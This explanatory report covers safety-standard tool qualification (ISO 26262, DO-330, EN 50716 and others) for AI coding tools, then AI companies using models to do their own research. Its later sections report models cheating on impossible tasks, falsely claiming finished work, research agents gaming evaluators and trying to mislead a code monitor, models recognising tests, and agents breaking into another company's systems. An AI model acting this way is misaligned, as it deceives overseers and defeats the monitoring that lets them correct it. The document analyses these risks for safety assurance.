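The tool guidance in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (PAS 8800, 2024) applies to AI that performs a vehicle function or acts as a safety mechanism. The document equates these uses with levels A1, A2 and C of TR 5469 and omits levels B1 and B2, which cover AI used only in development.

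PAS 8800's clause on confidence in software tools concerns the tools that engineers use to build AI models. It would cover a script that labels training images, but not a language model that writes the torque limiter. *Tool Management for Compliance*, by the software vendor Model Engineering Solutions, says that clause 11 of ISO 26262-8 offers a suitable way to qualify these model-building tools.

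In February 2026, ISO (2026) listed two proposals to build on PAS 8800, one for definitions and concepts and one for general requirements. It is unclear from their titles whether either will cover AI coding tools.

The third edition of ISO 26262 would be the natural place for a rule, especially Part 8, which contains the clause on tools. ISO closed comments on a working draft of that part on 3 March 2026 and scheduled a 12-week ballot of its members from 14 October. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, which covers software, is also at the ballot stage. In July, the consultancy Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) gave a much later timetable, with the ballot draft at the end of 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. ISO's date for the ballot is more authoritative, but publication could still slip into 2028.

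The AI content announced so far for the third edition of ISO 26262 concerns the vehicle itself. UL, which sells safety certification, says in *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition will adapt the software part to machine learning. Omnex lists training data validation and neural network drift among the gaps that the committees should close.

### Railways, medical devices, nuclear plant and MISRA

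Ladkin knew of no provision for code written by a language model in DO-178C, ISO 26262 or IEC 61508. Other fields have general rules on tools that would apply to such a model, but these rules don't show what the responsible bodies think of AI coding tools. The bodies may have taken positions elsewhere.

The European railway standard EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023 and kept the tool classes T1 to T3. Under EN 50128, a team could justify a T3 tool with evidence that its output met its specification or that the project would detect failures in the output. That wording suits an AI code generator if every function it writes is independently verified.

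For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance in September 2025 on software that manufacturers use in production and quality systems. Under the guidance, the more harm a failure of such software could cause, the more effort goes into checking it. The guidance doesn't cover validating software inside a device. If a model writes the dosing function of an infusion pump, the manufacturer has to verify and validate that function as part of the pump's design.

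In the nuclear industry, the 2003 edition of the US standard IEEE 7-4.3.2 lets a project justify a software tool either by validating it or by using it in such a way that later verification will find the defects it misses. Under the second option, a team could use a model to draft tests for a reactor's shutdown logic if engineers still derived their own full set of tests from the requirements.

The MISRA guidelines apply to C and C++ code whether a person or a tool wrote it. For automatically generated C code, MISRA has published advice relaxing some rules that mainly help human readers. These relaxations don't suit a language model's code, because engineers have to read that code to verify it.

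| Body and document | Date | Legal weight | Position on AI as a development tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC, TR 5469 | January 2024 | Informative report | In scope, at usage levels B1 and B2, without a worked example |
| ISO and IEC, TS 22440 | In draft | None yet | In scope, including verification; the draft has an annex on classifying and qualifying AI tools |
| ISO, PAS 8800 (cars) | December 2024 | Voluntary specification | No specific guidelines; covers tools for building AI models |
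| ISO 26262, third edition (cars) | In draft | None yet, so the 2018 edition applies | Announced AI content concerns the vehicle |
| EN 50716 (railways) | 2023 | Voluntary unless a contract or authority requires it | General tool classes; view of AI tools not established |
| FDA guidance (medical devices) | September 2025 | Non-binding | General, risk-based rule for production and quality software; view of AI coding tools not established |
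| IEEE 7-4.3.2 (nuclear plant) | 2003 edition | Industry standard that the US regulator has endorsed | General tool rule; regulators' view of AI tools not established |
| MISRA guidelines | Revised periodically | Voluntary, though contracts often require them | Same rules for all code; view of AI tools not established |

### A human in the loop

The most direct industry statement came from Charrier of Wind River, who called for a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes. He was speaking in London in June 2026, at a workshop of the Linux Foundation's ELISA project. Wind River sells operating systems for aircraft and other embedded equipment, so its customers have to get their software certified. Charrier marked his slides as work in progress and ended by asking for comments, so they represent one engineer's view, not a decision by the workshop.

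Charrier sees value in the tools. One of his examples is a model that works out the intended function of existing code and writes the missing requirements, which would help anyone who wants to certify Linux code developed without written requirements. The danger is that the model can turn a bug into a requirement, just as tests can accept a bug when their expected values come from the code. For a limiter with a reversed comparison, the model might write the requirement "return the higher of the two torques".

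He also asks how the developer trained the AI and whether anyone can explain its decisions. These questions matter more for a code generator than for a checking tool at TQL-5, which DO-330 treats as a black box.

Requiring "a human in the loop" is stricter than the existing aviation rule, because DO-178C lets a qualified checker verify a generator's output without a person repeating the work. It is also looser in one respect, because the person may trust the system too much, as EASA also warns.

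In contrast to Charrier, the conference paper *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* proposes a chain of AI tools for all the software work in Part 6 of ISO 26262, with a minimal number of human interventions. It also sets out requirements for qualifying such tools. The paper describes the concept as primarily theoretical, with no practical experience behind it, so the proposal is not evidence against Charrier.

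### Too much trust and too little

Thomas and Wagner presented *Culture Clashes* at a congress of the engineering society SAE in April 2026. They compare ways to reduce the risk from language models with those engineers already use for conventional automation. They conclude that the models can bring substantial benefits but are a "significant source of development risk" without suitable safeguards.

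They also treat rejecting AI tools without good reason as a risk, whereas most advice warns only against trusting them too much. If reviewers find 58 of 100 faults and an AI reviewer could find a third of the remaining 42, a team that bans the tool lets 14 more faults through to testing. The real number would probably be smaller, because the tool and the reviewers are likely to miss some of the same faults. But the ban still makes the product less safe if the reviewers would have worked just as carefully with the tool as without it.

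### Where the suppliers differ

Suppliers of development tools agree that someone or something other than the model should decide whether to accept its output. They disagree about who or what that should be, and they tend to recommend approaches that involve their own products.

| Speaker | Business | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qt | Static analysers | Keep AI out of the core analyser and run all AI-written code through it |
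| Parasoft | Test tools | Link AI-generated content to evidence that people can trace and rerun, with human approval of the final argument |
| Jama Software | Tools for managing requirements and evidence | Keep the evidence up to date as AI produces code faster |
| Validas | Tool qualification | Consider qualifying a tool, because checking its output by hand can cost more |
| LHP | Consultancy | Evaluate the whole AI workflow as a tool before assuming TCL1 |
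| NVIDIA | Chips and driving software; uses its own AI reviewer | Claim TCL1, with engineers and later checks behind the tool |

The suppliers' answers protect against different faults, though a commercial interest doesn't make any of them wrong. An analyser can miss a reversed comparison, and a test of a single function can miss a late response. Evidence management can show that someone ran the test, but not that its expected value was right. Suppliers have little reason to dwell on what their own products miss. Compiler vendors have less at stake, because the team has to compile the code whether a person or an AI wrote it.

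Parasoft and Validas disagree more substantially over cost. Parasoft advises keeping people in the process for each project, which makes sense for a team that generates a few hundred functions. Validas's argument gets stronger with volume, since qualifying a tool costs roughly the same whether it checks 500 functions or 50,000. This argument works for a conventional analyser or test tool, but much less well for a language model that changes every few months. Validas's *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications* applies the company's method to data tools for building AI, turning properties such as accuracy, integrity and completeness into lists of possible tool errors.

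Assessors such as the TÜV organisations also have an interest, because rules that require qualification create work for them. TÜV SÜD's slides on tool certificates cover conventional tools under the first edition of ISO 26262, so they don't show what the company would accept from a language model. A car supplier that wants to rely on TCL1 for an AI coding tool should therefore get its own assessor's view in writing before cutting any existing checks.

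## Does the same reasoning apply to AI systems that build AI?

AI companies now have their own models write code, run experiments and check results for the next models. The tool qualification rules for aircraft and cars don't cover this work, but it still matters, as it does under those rules, whether anyone relies on a tool's output without checking it.

### How much of the work do the models do?

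The available figures come from the companies themselves. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The figure counts lines that went into production. Company leaders have estimated 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. An outside researcher had doubted an earlier version of that claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

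In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work (level AL4), up from under 1% in February. At that level, the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the measured work reached AL5.

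On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

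### Which outputs earn credit?

No certification authority grants an AI company credit, but the company takes credit in practice whenever it skips or shortens a check because a model's output looks good. The aviation criteria apply to this work roughly as follows.

| Model's output | Effect of an undetected fault | Nearest aviation criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Training code and training data | The next model learns something its developers didn't intend | 1 |
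| Code review | A bug reaches production | 3, or 2 if engineers also drop other checks because of a clean report |
| Test suites and safety evaluations | Harmful behaviour goes unnoticed | 3, or 2 if the company also drops another evaluation because of the result |
| Monitoring of agents | An unauthorised action goes unnoticed | 3, or 2 if the company also relaxes other safeguards because alerts are rare |

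Criterion 1 fits training code only indirectly. Training code produces the model's weights, so a fault in it can put an error into the model, even though the code isn't part of the finished model, just as a compiler isn't part of an aircraft.

These criteria matter only where nobody verifies the output. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The existing checks had missed all of those bugs, so the estimate supports adding an AI reviewer but not removing human ones. Anthropic also says that human review has become a bottleneck. It doesn't give the share of merged code that a person reads, so outsiders can't tell how much credit to give the AI reviewer.

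In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system that examines their work afterwards flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Human reviewers would therefore miss a serious case that was ranked low, just as engineers who rely on an AI warning filter miss real defects.

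A separate monitor screens the agents' actions before they carry them out, and in August it blocked about one action in 47,000. It is closer to a safety mechanism in a finished product than to a development tool.

### An AI researcher with a measurable result

Alignment research tries to make models behave as their developers intend. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents did some of this research and a separate program scored their results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models. The behaviours included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and exploiting flaws in a goal instead of doing what the user wanted.

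Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any score. A Claude monitor then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test data. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour and sent it to an evaluator that kept the test examples hidden.

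The evaluator used three to five public tests for each problem. For each test, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

It then combined the results with a geometric mean. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore couldn't win by improving only on easy tests.

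The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with the lowest figure for agreeing with false beliefs and the highest for exploiting flawed goals. They also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

This arrangement resembles an untrusted generator with a separate checker, but the checker is weaker than a proof checker. Language models grade answers in some of the tests, and Opus 4.8 powers both the agents and the monitor that reads their code, so both could overlook the same shortcut. The tests also only approximate the behaviour the company wants. When the agents optimised for a single test, the result didn't generalise, much as code can satisfy a weak specification without behaving as intended.

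Researchers with experience in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the ten problems, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues narrowed their claim. They removed "reliably" from the title and wrote that the methods "largely" preserved the models' other abilities.

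### When AI judges AI

No such evaluator exists for Anthropic's index of AI-led research. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the calculation. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude then investigated how staff and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned a level from AL0 to AL5.

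Using a separate copy doesn't make the rating independent, because both copies may share the same idea of what "leading" a task means. People could check the index by rating a random sample themselves. If they rated 400 tasks and put 26% of them at AL4, the 95% interval would run from about 22% to 30%, assuming each task counts equally. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor measurements like this one, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

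In another study, Anthropic tested its AI judge for bias by having Claude compare researchers' decisions with next steps that models suggested. When the researcher had made a poor decision, Claude preferred the suggestion from the company's best model 64% of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A judge that simply favoured AI would have preferred the models in both cases.

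The index needs no qualification as long as nobody skips a safety check because of it. It would need qualification if a company used it to argue that its safeguards were sufficient because AI led only a small share of its research. Claude's ratings would then be part of the safety evidence, and someone would have to verify them.

Combining several AI results also risks common-cause error. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that research agents share weights, training data and methods. The company therefore can't multiply the miss rates of several AI-run evaluations to get a combined miss rate, just as a software team can't do this for its generator and AI reviewer.

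### A product without a specification

Unlike a torque limiter, a general-purpose model has no exact specification. Its developers want it to be honest, to respect limits on what it may do, and to behave well in situations nobody has listed. Engineers can't write these goals as a formula, and people may disagree about whether a particular answer meets them.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp, but deciding whether the experiment shows that a future model will be safe is fuzzy, and people's judgement on such questions can be consistently wrong. The ten problems in Anthropic's experiment are unusually easy to measure, so good results on them don't establish that agents can make the harder judgements.

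The developer also can't safely find mistakes by trying the product. Bowkis and colleagues argue that other sciences correct wrong conclusions through later experiments, whereas a company that wrongly judges a powerful model safe may deploy it before anyone notices the error. Aircraft makers can't safely rely on flights to find rare failures either, but they can compare the code with its requirements before the first flight.

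### A tool that builds its successor

Unlike the flight software that a compiler produces, a model trained with the help of another model may go on to help train the next one. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation supplies the evidence that the next one is safe. If an assessment wrongly judges an unsafe model to be safe, that model helps to produce the next assessment.

Anthropic has tried part of this process. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before that version had gone through most of the company's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The test covered only the ten chosen problems.

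Qualifying the older model would not make the company's task much easier. To rely on the model's safety research without checking it, the company would need evidence that the model is honest and competent and stays within its instructions. These are largely the same properties the company wants to establish for the new model. Aviation engineers avoid this circularity because they can test a code generator against its translation rules without first knowing whether the aircraft is safe.

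Version changes make the problem worse. A car supplier can keep using one pinned version of an AI model for years, but an AI company can't, because it replaces its models with better ones.

### Faults that aren't accidents

Tool qualification assumes that a faulty tool fails in the same way whether or not somebody is assessing it. This holds for a compiler with a bug in its macro handling, but it might not hold for a language model, because the model's output depends on everything in its input, including signs that the task is a test.

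Models already conceal things in some circumstances. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes an interview in which Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI's tests did catch the problem.

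Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating by their research agents and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%:

- 26 resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would raise its score;
- 10 built training data that imitated the tests;
- eight tried to mislead the monitor that approved their methods.

Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported method. The monitor's miss rate is unknown, but if it caught 80% of the cheating, about ten more cases went unnoticed.

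A model that recognises tests could also undermine the validation trials. Experiments since 2025 have found that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use, though this alone doesn't mean they behave worse outside tests. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made their larger models more aware of being evaluated. AI-written tests may give models more clues. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that saves a test for hidden intentions as "scheming_test.py", a file name that the model under test can read.

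The effect on the statistics can be severe. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it believes that a task is real, and it recognises a share *r* of *n* clean trials as tests. Only n(1 − r) trials then provide any evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the usual upper bound of 3/n on the error rate becomes

3 / (n(1 − r))

With 30,000 clean trials, the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 if the model recognises 99% of them. If it recognises all of them, the trials provide no evidence about real use. A team that doesn't know *r* can't calculate the bound.

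*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, summarises Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that report, Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models automating research was very low, because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of entry-level researchers. Anthropic has since reported that Opus 4.8's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its written reasoning, where a monitor can find them. It is "cautiously optimistic" that its monitor caught most of the cheating, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

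Both arguments are reasonable for the models they describe. However, the argument from limited ability has weakened because the share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in the six months after that report. The argument from visible reasoning holds only if a model's reasoning reveals its intentions, so the company has to test this again for each new model.

When an output has an exact specification, a fixed checker like the one in Necula's proof-carrying code can catch deliberate faults as well as accidental ones. An AI company could use this approach for some of its infrastructure code, but not to judge whether a new model is safe, because model safety has no exact specification.

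### Safety cases before training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful behaviour, and "frontier" refers to the most capable models. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a kind of assurance case that supports the decision to deploy a system.

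OpenAI wants the argument made before training continues, because a model can do harm before release. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI then delayed its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

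The proposed contents go beyond a single test result. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes sections on alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Developers would also track whether a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. The table compares the proposal with tool qualification in aviation.

| | Tool qualification under DO-330 | OpenAI's proposed safety case |
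|---|---|---|
| Subject | One tool, for a stated use on one project | One training run |
| Standard of proof | Objectives fixed by the tool qualification level | An argument about risk, under guidelines that are still changing |
| Challenge | Independent verification for some objectives | A colleague outside the team writes a dissent report, and the team must answer it |
| Decision | The certification authority accepts or rejects the evidence | Senior leaders review the case, and each can veto the run |
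| Change | Impact analysis, then repeated verification where needed | A plan to pause affected runs if a new problem undermines the case |
| Kind of fault | Accidental | Accidental or deliberate |

DO-330 has no direct counterpart to the dissent report or to the automatic pause when staff don't answer an urgent alert. Both would help against a model that hides its faults. The biggest weakness is that the company judges its own case. Auditors would get enough access to check the claims, but unlike a certification authority, they couldn't refuse approval.

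In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models gain unexpected abilities as they become more capable. By 18 November, the company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

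The safety case may depend on unchecked AI output. Under the guidelines, agents look for flaws in the training environments and repair them, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes. If these agents report no flaws and the safety case cites that result, the company is using an AI reviewer's report as evidence of safety. Whoever writes the dissent report could test how reliable that evidence is by planting known flaws in some environments, without telling the agents, and counting how many they find.
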